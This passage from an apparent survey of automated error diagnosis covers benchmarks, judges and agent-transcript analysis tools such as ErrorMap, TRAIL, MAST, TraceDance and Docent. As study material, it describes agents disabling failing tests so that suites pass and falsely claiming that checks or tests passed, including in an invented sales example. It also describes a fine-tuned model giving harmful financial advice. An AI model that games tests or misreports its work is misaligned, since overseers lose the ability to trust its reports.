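The overall percentages can't be simple shares of the 7,049 failures, because logical reasoning errors would then number about 640, and the paper counts 947 on the three reasoning benchmarks alone. The percentages may instead be averages that weight every dataset equally. Elsewhere, the paper ranks logical reasoning errors as the most common type, so which type is most common seems to depend on the weighting.

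The researchers point out that missing required elements are a common but little studied type of error. Some of these errors may be due more to the benchmark than to the model. When asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and described its use and risks. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc, so ErrorMap recorded an omission. But it isn't clear from the question that the user wanted that list.

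The paper reports that about 44% of errors on the three reasoning benchmarks were not mainly reasoning errors. The counts match this figure if four types count as reasoning errors: logical errors, incomplete reasoning, incorrect identification and misinterpreting the task. Half of the remaining errors are computation errors, which ErrorAtlas defines to include "faulty derivations".

In one error of this type, a model had to count the regions that nine planes create. It answered 166 instead of 48 because, according to the describer, it wrongly used a formula for planes with no special alignment. Choosing the wrong formula is arguably a reasoning error. The formula for n such planes is (n³ + 5n + 6) / 6, which gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must have made another mistake that the diagnosis doesn't mention.

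The 44% falls to 22% if computation errors count as reasoning errors, and rises to 62% if only the two types with "reasoning" in their names do. The counts still support the broader point that models fail reasoning benchmarks for many reasons, including leaving things out and choosing the wrong option after correct work.

### Comparison with labels written by people

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 120 of GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark. It attributes 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question, with 10% left as "other". ErrorMap, applied to the same benchmark, produced five types: logical errors, factual errors, mathematical mistakes, misinterpreted prompts and incomplete answers. The ErrorMap paper reports a similar distribution for GPT-4o, except that two of ErrorMap's types correspond to one of the human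 categories and none is "other".

This is encouraging but weak evidence. With 120 errors, the 39% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Totals can also match when individual labels are wrong. For example, if a describer labels ten reasoning errors as factual and ten factual errors as reasoning, the totals stay the same.

The choice of types also affects each type's share of the errors. ErrorAtlas labels only 2.5% of errors on the three reasoning benchmarks as factual, far below the 35% that people attributed to missing knowledge on MMLU-Pro. The two figures cover different models and questions, and Omni-MATH contains only math problems. But some gaps in knowledge probably ended up under "Incorrect Identification", which includes confusing one concept with another, so a low share of "factual errors" doesn't show that models rarely lack facts.

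### Testing coverage and label accuracy

A useful taxonomy should have a suitable type for nearly every error. ErrorMap reports 95.2% coverage for ErrorAtlas, but its counts give slightly different figures. It describes 295 of the 7,049 errors as uncovered, which gives 95.8% coverage. If the 48 errors it calls "hard to analyze" are not already among the 295, coverage is 95.1%. It also reports that only one error fell under "Other", but its appendix lists that category for 15 models, which requires at least 15 errors.

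These discrepancies hardly change the overall result. A bigger problem is that broad types make high coverage easy to achieve. ErrorAtlas defines a logical reasoning error as failing in inference, deduction or "applying correct reasoning steps", which could describe almost any wrong answer to a hard question.

To test whether errors were in the right type, the researchers used the same lenient test as TnT-LLM. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose an error's assigned type over a random one 92% of the time. But if every error were in the second-best of the 17 types, a perfect judge would still choose the assigned type in 15 out of 16 comparisons, for a score of 94%.

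In a separate test, the judge received the original question, the wrong answer and the describer's diagnosis, and rated 91.1% of the diagnoses correct. However, it is easier to accept a plausible explanation than to find the right one. When the researchers reworded the describer's instructions and compared 100 labels by hand, 25% named a different error than before.

### Comparing each diagnosis with a person's

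*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compares a describer's diagnoses with ones that people wrote independently. The describer names the most important issue in each failed output. It also receives information about how the answer was scored and, where relevant, the documents the system retrieved, because the problem may lie outside the model.

A language model then sorts the diagnoses one by one. Suppose the model being tested has to rewrite rude Russian sentences politely. The first diagnosis is "answers in English instead of Russian", so the method creates a type for it. The second, "adds an unnecessary comment", doesn't fit that type, so the method creates another. The third, "switches to English halfway through", fits the first type, whose count rises to two. Each decision requires only the current diagnosis and the list of types so far. But the method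 never merges or redefines types, so it can keep adding unrelated errors to a type that was too broad from the start.

The researchers labeled 297 failures by hand from 12 datasets, which included translation, math and question answering. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each describer's diagnosis named the same issue as their own.

| Describer | Diagnoses that matched the person's |
|---|---|
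| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7% |

Claude's verdicts were also imperfect. Strong models used in this role agreed with a person on 85 to 90% of 50 test cases. If Claude was right 87.5% of the time and equally likely to err in either direction, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be about 72%.

GPT-4o's diagnoses matched human ones for 94% of failures at converting a sentence into a structured pizza order, but for only 19% of failures on questions from lifestyle forums. It did worse when the problem was unexpected. In one case, the scoring software searched for a name in Russian letters, but the answer gave it in English letters. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, which cannot prevent software from finding a name. In another case, the system had cut off the answer at its length limit.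 The human diagnosis identified this cause, which a developer could address by raising the limit, while GPT-4o described the answer only as incomplete. Chirkova and colleagues consider both diagnoses correct, although they counted as a mismatch.

Newer describers probably do better, but the many planted errors that ReasoningLens missed show that diagnosis was still difficult in 2026.

### Why 92% and two-thirds can both be right

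ErrorMap's scores and Chirkova and colleagues' results come from tests of very different difficulty.

| Test | Question for the judge | "Yes" or correct |
|---|---|---|
| ErrorMap's types | Does the assigned type fit better than a random one? | 92% |
| ErrorMap's diagnoses | Does this diagnosis explain the error? | 91% |
| GPT-4o's diagnoses | Does this diagnosis match the person's? | 66% |

For the answer that the system cut off, the label "Incomplete answer" fits much better than a random type such as "Unit Conversion Error", so it would pass ErrorMap's first test. A judge might also accept it as an explanation. The label fails only when someone compares it with "reached the length limit". The describers and datasets also differ, so the table doesn't show which method is more accurate.

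Chirkova and colleagues also compared their groups of errors with groups that people made, using the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groups, 0 for agreement expected by chance). They ran the same comparison on synthetic diagnoses, which GPT-4o produced by rewording a known set of issues.

| Grouping method | Real failures | Synthetic diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one by one | 0.14 | 0.73 |
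| GPT-4o, all at once | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one by one | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all at once | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one by one | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all at once | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| K-means on embeddings | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Sorting diagnoses one by one helped most when the model was weak or the collection was large. When GPT-4o read all the synthetic diagnoses at once, its score fell from 1 with 100 diagnoses to 0.05 with 1,000. But every method scored low on real failures, so the paper's claim that its reports resemble those written by people is generous, at least for the grouping.

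Wrong diagnoses explain only part of the gap between real and synthetic data. On grade-school math, 88% of GPT-4o's diagnoses matched, yet its groups scored only 0.04. People can group the same errors in different ways. For the pizza orders, the human labeler separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, while the describer combined them as "Entity Mislabeling". Without a comparison between two people's groups, it is hard to say how high a score to expect.

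### How wrong diagnoses distort the totals

Wrong diagnoses may not cancel out across many errors, because a describer can favor one explanation. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 50 come from missing knowledge, 30 from faulty reasoning and 20 from omitting part of the answer. Suppose also that the describer recognizes half of the knowledge errors, 90% of the reasoning errors and 60% of the omissions, and misdiagnoses the rest as shown below. These rates are invented, but they make 64% of the diagnoses correct, close to GPT-4o's result.

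| True cause | Errors | Diagnosed as knowledge | Diagnosed as reasoning | Diagnosed as omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Faulty reasoning | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Omission | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Reported total | 100 | 28 | 60 | 12 |

The report would present reasoning as the main problem, although missing knowledge causes half of the errors. It would also make a fix for missing knowledge look partly like an improvement in reasoning. If giving the model a search tool prevented 30 of the 50 knowledge errors, the reported number of reasoning errors would fall from 60 to 45, even though the model's reasoning had not changed.

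Adding more errors doesn't remove this bias, and agreement between two describers doesn't rule it out. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, had Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B critique the same reasoning steps. On one part of the benchmark, the share of errors in each type differed by at most three percentage points between the two models. But they would agree just as closely if both mistook gaps in knowledge for faulty reasoning. A developer can instead check a random sample from each reported type by hand. In the example, this would show that about 40% of the "reasoning errors" were really gaps in knowledge.

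Some recorded errors are caused by mistakes in the benchmark rather than by the model. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found mistakes in more than 9% of the questions it examined from MMLU, the widely used predecessor of MMLU-Pro. As models improve, such mistakes account for a larger share of the recorded errors. Suppose 90 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers all 90 correctly but is marked wrong. If the model also gets 5% of the other 910 questions wrong, the benchmark records about 136 errors, two-thirds of which come from the answer key. ErrorMap allows the describer to report that it found no error, but also tells the describer that someone has labeled the response incorrect, which may encourage it to find one.

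### Whether the types are causes

An error type can describe a mistake correctly without identifying its cause. The ErrorMap paper gives the example of a model that writes "mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome". The model may not have learned that another molecule, tRNA, does this, or it may have learned it but confused the two names. Either cause produces the same sentence, so analyzing the output alone can't distinguish them.

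*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that discussions of errors often mix up: individual failures, the named categories researchers put them in, the underlying ways a model fails, and the fixes developers can apply. Only the underlying failure modes are causes, and nobody can observe them directly. The categories are a rough guide to them and depend on how finely researchers divide the errors. ErrorMap's instructions, for example, allow at most 25 types at each step, so ErrorAtlas's 17 types are little evidence that models fail in only a few ways.

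Names can also suggest different causes for the same errors. When Gemma built a new set of types from scratch for GRACE, most of the errors corresponding to the type "Confusion" went into "Relational Reasoning Error". A developer might clarify the source text to fix "confusion" but train the model to fix a "reasoning error". Precise definitions can at least make the sorting more consistent. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives criteria for what each of its 18 types of agent error includes and excludes.

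### Choosing what to fix

One fix can address several types of error. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python can prevent errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion. They estimate the value of a fix by multiplying each type's share of all errors by the fraction of those errors the fix removes, then adding the results. In ErrorAtlas, computation errors make up 8.5% of the total, counting errors 4.7% and unit conversion errors 1.8%. If Python removed 70%, 40% and 90% of these, it would prevent 9.4% of all errors. These removal rates are assumptions, and the actual rates depend on what causes the errors. Python would correct a multiplication mistake but would not stop a model from applying the wrong formula.

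Keeping the error types fixed helps when comparing two versions of a model. ErrorMap used the ErrorAtlas types to compare Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete less often. The paper suggests that a developer who needs calculations may prefer Pro, while Flash may be enough for writing. The comparison counted errors, which is safer than comparing shares. If formatting causes 20 of one model's 100 errors and 60 of another's 400, the second model has the lower share (15% against 20%) but makes three times as many formatting errors.

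The number or share of errors of each type doesn't show how serious they are. A wrong date and an invented court ruling could both count as one factual error, but the second could do much more harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the severity of errors by 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions and found large differences in severity between models with the same accuracy.

The most useful types point to a fix that a developer can test. In the Cangjie experiments, "foreign syntax" errors indicated that the models didn't know the language's rules. Cheng and colleagues tried adding a syntax summary of about 2,100 tokens to each prompt, which gave the best balance between accuracy and cost among the methods that didn't use agents. "Missing required element" is less specific, because the remedy might be a clearer prompt, a higher length limit or further training. A developer would have to try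 each one on the same questions to see which reduces the omissions.

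## Describing recurring failures in agent transcripts

An agent's transcript records the user's request, the agent's messages, and each tool call and its result. Unlike a reasoning trace, it includes actions with effects outside the text, such as deleting a file or sending an email. An agent can complete its task and still behave badly along the way, for example by disabling a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass.

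The final response is therefore poor evidence of what happened. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues tested this in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), using 637 pairs of records from a personal assistant, with a fault planted in one record of each pair. A judge that saw only the request and the final response flagged 51% of the faulty records and 68% of the clean ones. With the full transcript, it flagged 84% of the faulty records and 13% of the clean ones. But even a full transcript can be misleading. When an attempt to save a change had silently failed, the judge with the transcript still flagged clean records more often than faulty ones. It could not see the stored data, where the failure would have been visible.

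Transcripts can also be too long for a model to read at once. Those in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for software repairs. The full software transcripts were too long for three of the eight models tested.

### How the diagnosis depends on what the describer sees

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the total sales for March 2026 to a report and to run the checks before finishing. The correct total is 52,700.

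| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the data files | One file for 2025 and one for 2026 |
| 2 | Opens the 2025 file | Last year's sales |
| 3 | Adds up the March sales | 41,200 |
| 4 | Runs the checks | Failed: total does not match the 2026 ledger |
| 5 | Writes 41,200 in the report | Saved |
| 6 | Tells the user that the total is 41,200 and all checks passed | |

A describer given only step 6 and the correct total will probably report a calculation error, although the agent's arithmetic was right. A describer given steps 4 to 6 can report that the agent ignored a failed check and lied about it. Only a describer that reads from the start can report that the agent opened the wrong file.

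These diagnoses suggest different fixes. A calculator would not help, clearer file names might prevent step 2, and software that blocks the report until the checks pass would also catch many other mistakes. ErrorMap records only the first major error, so it would record step 2 and omit the false claim, which is a separate and arguably worse failure.

People don't always agree on the failing step either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators marked it in 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. For the benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts discussed every uncertain case until they all agreed on one responsible agent and one step. Its answer key therefore lists only one correct step, even where another choice was reasonable.

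### Locating errors in long transcripts

TRAIL tests whether a model can find errors and name their types. Its 148 transcripts come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark and fixing software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Four annotators with experience in software debugging went through each transcript step by step and marked 841 errors of 21 types, such as misreading a tool's output or abandoning the goal. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the total, partly because Deshpande and colleagues had added constraints to the software tasks, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

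Reviewers later changed the labels on about 5% of the steps they checked. The researchers treat this as high agreement, but accepting an existing label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

The table shows how many of the marked errors three judges found. Sanayei and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol both with TRAIL's original method, in which the judge reads the transcript once, and with their own system, Sauron.

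| Judge | Research: right step | Research: right step and type | Software: right step | Software: right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one reading (2026) | 55% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron (2026) | 73% | 44% | 43% | 10% |

The newer model did little better than the older one when it read each transcript once, though small differences in scoring make the comparison approximate. Changing the method helped much more. Sauron considers the error types in small groups and retrieves short pieces of the transcript as needed. A separate check then compares each claim with the passage it cites, and Sauron can use only claims that pass. This roughly doubled the cost, to $841 for the whole benchmark.

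Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Sanayei and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of marked errors that the judge finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of the judge's reported errors that are marked. A judge that reports two of a transcript's four marked errors and nothing else scores 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

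Simple guesses are also a useful baseline. A program trained to pick out the failing step in *RecordRoute* (2026) was right 82% of the time on kinds of task it had not seen in training, but 49.0% of the time on unfamiliar agent software. Always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4% on that software. The same guess would do badly on TRAIL, where the error lies on average about halfway through the research transcripts and a quarter of the way through the software ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

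A describer must also distinguish errors from ordinary exploration. An agent that searches for a document, finds nothing and tries other words has not necessarily made a mistake. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* keeps such harmless dead ends in its test transcripts because a judge that flags every failed action would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

### A taxonomy for teams of agents

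Finding the failing step helps repair one run, but a developer with thousands of runs needs to know which failures recur. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. Six experts read 150 transcripts, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted failures without a preset list. Each expert spent over 20 hours on this. In each of three rounds, three annotators then labeled five transcripts, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions.

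The result was 14 types of failure in three categories. OpenAI's o1 then applied them to 1,642 transcripts.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%) |

The annotators needed several rounds to reach a kappa of 0.88, and they reached 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement on a different taxonomy was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between types were unclear. Agreement between two language models was not much better in *BenchTrace* (2026). Their kappa for a failure's type ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, even when they had found the failure in roughly the same steps.

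With a few labeled examples in its prompt, o1 matched the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failure types are absent from most transcripts. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were wrong. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58. The agreement studies covered only 21 transcripts in total.

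Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organize the agents rather than from weak models. Their best evidence is an experiment on ChatDev, in which agents with roles such as chief executive and programmer write software together. ChatDev's reviewers often checked little more than whether the code compiled, so a chess program could pass without following the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised the success rate by 15.6% with the same model. This shows that design matters in ChatDev, but not that design flaws cause every failure labeled "system design".

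MAST's list of failure types also depends on the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It finds no counterpart to three of those types, including repeated steps, the most common one.

### From a loose description to a checkable one

A description like "the agent overstates its success" is vague enough that two judges may apply it differently. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tie such descriptions to events that a program can find in a transcript. They collected 75,076 sessions from Claude Code, a coding tool, and 177,481 from OpenClaw, which handles tasks such as messages and schedules. In most of the sessions, the model acting through these tools was one of ByteDance's Doubao models, so the findings don't describe Anthropic's Claude.

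The researchers reserved 10,000 sessions from each tool for discovering behaviors:

1. A cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extracts possible bad behaviors from the sessions, with evidence.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol groups equivalent behaviors into candidate families.
3. The researchers select recurring families by hand, keeping only those that a program can locate from recorded events.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a specification for each family. It includes an *anchor*, which is a program that searches for candidate cases, and a criterion that the cheap model uses to confirm them.
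5. The researchers review each specification by hand, along with the cases it retrieves.

They used 28 families in their evaluation. The table pairs three of them with looser descriptions of the same problem.

| Loose description | Family | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates its success | Test-pass claim without a test run | A claim that tests passed, without a successful test or build result to support it |
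| Doesn't learn from failure | Unchanged retries after failure | The same tool call again after it has failed |
| Careless with files | Stale rewrite after edit conflict | A new edit after a conflict, without rereading the file |

In the invented sales transcript, step 6 would fit the first family, because the only recorded check had failed.

Small mistakes in a specification can change which sessions it finds. One specification was meant to find agents that start using a new software package without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. The first version required the agent to edit that list later, so it selected agents that eventually added the package and excluded those that never did. After GPT-5.6 Sol corrected this, matching sessions rose from 3 to 32.

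Confirmation matters because anchors are crude. In one session, an agent tried to install a package and got an error message that listed several solutions, such as creating a virtual environment. The message also contained the text "user = true", and the anchor flagged the agent's next attempt because it lacked that text. This was a poor reason, since the agent had used an equivalent setting. The cheap model still confirmed the case because the agent had tried none of the main solutions and got the same error again.

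To test the results, two people checked each of 100 confirmed cases. Both found the behavior in 84 cases, and both rejected four. They disagreed on most of the rest.

This test doesn't show how many cases the anchors miss, so Min and colleagues also had the cheap model read some sessions directly and checked whether the anchors found the cases it confirmed. The anchors found all 8 cases of files overwritten after a conflict, but only 42 of 67 cases of reassuring claims despite unresolved problems. The anchor for the second behavior looked for reassurance after a tool error, so it missed cases where the user had reported a problem without a tool error. The number of cases an anchor finds is therefore not a reliable estimate of how common a behavior is.

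With a budget of 10 million tokens, anchors led to an average of 57 sessions with a confirmed behavior, compared with 17 for direct reading. But anchors require a program that can recognize the same action in different forms. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of software agents, needed 45 parsers to sort 184 patterns of action into six categories, such as exploration.

Min and colleagues also turned the confirmed cases into tests. They cut each transcript just before the bad behavior, had nine other models write the next turn, and graded the responses. The models passed 26.7% of the time on average, and 37% of the time in cases involving claims about tests. These figures may make the models look worse than they are, since 57% of the failed responses avoided the bad behavior but did not fully meet the grading standard. Responses that began with a to-do list passed only 4.6%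 of the time, perhaps because the test ended before the model could act on the list.

### Searching transcripts with Docent

Developers can investigate their own agents with Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce that summarizes, searches and clusters transcripts (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*). A user might ask, "Does the agent attempt to access files that don't exist?" A language model answers the question for each transcript separately, as in Clio, and a second step groups the answers by root cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). If the first step had described the sales transcript only as a "calculation error", the second step could not have identified the wrong file as the cause.

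Docent can also help turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a judge. By 2026, Transluce had added an agent that investigates a whole collection of transcripts, for example to find out why a new model version scores lower than the old one. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the agent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, so a user can check a diagnosis against the transcripts. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes how Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

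The most convincing published example, reported in *Introducing Docent*, includes a test of the diagnosis. On the InterCode benchmark, Docent found that agents were trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Installing those packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the environment had caused some of the failures that the benchmark counted against the model.

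## Checking a description on outputs the describer has not seen

A describer can write a clear, plausible but false statement, and a reader cannot tell from the wording that it is false. A statement can also be trivial, such as "model A responds to the user's question", or true only of the outputs that the describer read.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in other models' text and images, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new requests. When the searching model relied only on its own judgment, an estimated 40% to 95% of the patterns it reported were false, depending on how it searched.

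### Frequency, accuracy and the net score

Kempf and colleagues have a judge compare each statement with held-out response pairs from 500 prompts. The judge answers A, B or neither, without knowing which model wrote which response or which model the statement is supposed to fit. A verdict is "right" if it picks the expected model and "wrong" if it picks the other. Two numbers summarize the verdicts:

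frequency f = (right + wrong) / all pairs

accuracy a = right / (right + wrong)

Other methods use a single net score, which is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all pairs. VibeCheck's separability is a score of this kind. A share f × a of all pairs is right and a share f × (1 − a) is wrong, so

net score = f × a − f × (1 − a) = f(2a − 1)

Very different statements can therefore have the same net score.

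| Statement | Right | Wrong | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A is more formal" | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70% | 71% | 0.30 |
| "Model A ends with a joke" | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |

In this invented example, formality is a weak tendency that shows up in most pairs. A closing joke is less common but always identifies the model.

A judge that guesses can make the second kind of statement look like the first. Kempf and colleagues tell their judge to try four tie-breakers before it answers "neither". Suppose the judge is right about the 30 jokes but also picks a response at random in 40 pairs where neither response ends with one. About 20 guesses will be right and 20 wrong, which gives the numbers in the first row. Random guesses cancel out in the net score, but they raise the frequency and lower the accuracy. Frequencies from two studies are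 comparable only if their judges were equally likely to answer "neither" when neither response fits the description.

### What 17 pairs can establish

For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the describer's statement about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs).

A useless statement would have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of being right all 17 times, so the difference is almost certainly real. The observed accuracy is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 100%, because a statement with a true accuracy of 80.5% would still be right all 17 times in 2.5% of cases (0.805^17 = 0.025). The usual margin-of-error formula, which is based on a(1 − a), would give a margin of zero here.

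The interval also assumes that the 17 pairs are independent. WildChat contains many similar prompts, and if five of the pairs came from near copies of one prompt, they would provide little more evidence than a single pair.

A statement can be important even when the behavior it describes is rare. The statement about harmful advice has a net score of only 0.034, while the statement that the same model gives shorter responses scores 0.73. Ranking the statements by net score would therefore put the dangerous behavior near the bottom.

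Frequency also depends on how the statement is worded. A broader statement about the same model, covering advice that is counterintuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice, had a frequency of 17.2%. A developer asking how often the model gives bad advice could therefore get 3% or 17% from the same responses.

### Testing many statements at once

Some useless statements in a long list will pass by luck, even on held-out outputs. A useless statement that applies to only five held-out pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about all five. Among 40 such statements, the chance that at least one has perfect accuracy is 72%.

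A common remedy is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It uses each statement's *p-value*, the probability that a useless statement would do at least as well by chance. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of statements. The statement with the largest p-value that is within its limit passes, along with every statement that has a smaller p-value. For example, suppose five of ten statements have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other five have p-values above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so only the first three statements pass. The procedure keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false statements among those that pass, at or below 5%.

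*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* applies this procedure to three altered Llama models. For each model, a describer wrote 135 statements, one for each group of questions about personality and values. A judge then read one new response at a time, without being told its source, and scored how well it matched each side of the statement.

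| Alteration | Statements that passed, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Training on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 108 |
| Direct edits to ten facts | 41 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 |

The zero is reassuring because the describer wrote 135 statements about the third model. If all of them were useless, an uncorrected 5% test would still pass about seven.

A statement can pass even if part of it is false. On another set of prompts, one statement that passed was that the model with edited facts turns entertainers into political figures, often with links to the USSR or Albania. The judge could have recognized the model from the politics alone, whether or not the countries were right. The countries are credible here because one edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania.

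A statement may also hold only for the kind of prompt that produced it. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers took the statements that had passed and tested them on other groups of questions too. When the judge scored one response from each model, its scores put the two in the right order 74% of the time on the original kind of question and 69% on other kinds. Most of the differences therefore carried over, at least within this set of questions.

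When Madras and colleagues set aside half of their requests for testing and applied a related correction, the false discovery rate fell to around their 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Their own method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% limit, partly because it sets its threshold according to how many statements it tested, while the others must fix the number of statements in advance.

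All of these guarantees require fresh data. If a researcher rewords a statement after seeing it fail and tests it again on the same pairs, those pairs are no longer held out.

### Describer and features on the same models

Kempf and colleagues used frequency and accuracy to compare a describer with the method based on sparse autoencoder features. A language model first rewrote the feature-based statements so that both sets had the same style. The researchers applied both methods to the fine-tuned Qwen and its original, to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and to the Gemma model with the hidden assumption about gender. Neither method found that assumption. The table shows shortened versions of some statements about the fine-tuned Qwen and the newer Gemini.

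| Model | Method | Statement | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Describer | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Features | Gives counterintuitive or potentially harmful advice | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Features | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 3.3 |
| Qwen | Describer | Gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 4.0 |
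| Gemini | Describer | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | Features | Uses more of the symbols that form tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Describer | Structures responses with headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 3.0 |
| Gemini | Features | Uses more headings and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% | 2.7 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the fine-tuned models, both averaging above 87%. On the Gemini versions, accuracy averaged 63% for the describer and 72% for features, probably because the differences between the versions were subtler. Neither method consistently produced statements with higher frequency.

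The clearest difference was in abstraction, which three language models rated from 1 (single words or symbols) to 5 (broad behavior). The describer's statements averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, and the feature-based ones between 2.4 and 3.5. A higher rating isn't always better, because a concrete statement like "uses more pipe characters" is easy to verify, even though "uses tables" is easier to understand.

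The same three models rated how interesting each statement would be if true. These ratings are hard to trust because the statement about connecting words got 4.3 out of 5, while the plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice, which is surely more important to a developer, got only 2.7.

Direct counts confirm the differences in Qwen's response length (68.1 tokens against 495.8) and in Gemini's use of tables (13.9% of responses against 0.7%). The difference for tables is 13.2 percentage points, reasonably close to the net score of 10.6 points that the judge's ratings gave the describer's statement.

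The describer also said that the fine-tuned Qwen often invents facts, but no such count exists for this statement. The statement had an accuracy of 71% and a frequency of 39%. However, the judge was told not to use outside knowledge, so it could catch contradictions with the prompt but was not supposed to check facts about the world. Some of its verdicts on this statement may reflect how confident a response sounded.

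### How reliable the judge is

Checking a description on held-out outputs guards against patterns that appeared in the original sample by chance, but not against a mistake that the judge makes every time. Kempf and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to note differences and to judge the final statements. If the model mistakes bluntness for danger when noting differences, it will probably do so again when judging.

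The order of the responses can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small open-weight models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. The swap changed 32% to 50% of verdicts on JudgeBench, a judge benchmark with reference verdicts, and 17% to 38% on another set of comparisons. On JudgeBench, the first verdict was right about half the time in pairs where the swap changed it, and 60% to 69% of the time in the other pairs. Presenting the responses in random order, as Kempf and colleagues do, turns this bias into noise. If 30% of verdicts depended only on the order and the rest were right, the measured accuracy would be 85%.

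A judge may give different verdicts on identical input. Ayyagari (2026) ran four commercial judges ten times with their randomness setting at zero in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge. For the main judge, this noise mostly averaged out over a whole benchmark, so it matters more for statements that apply to only a few pairs.

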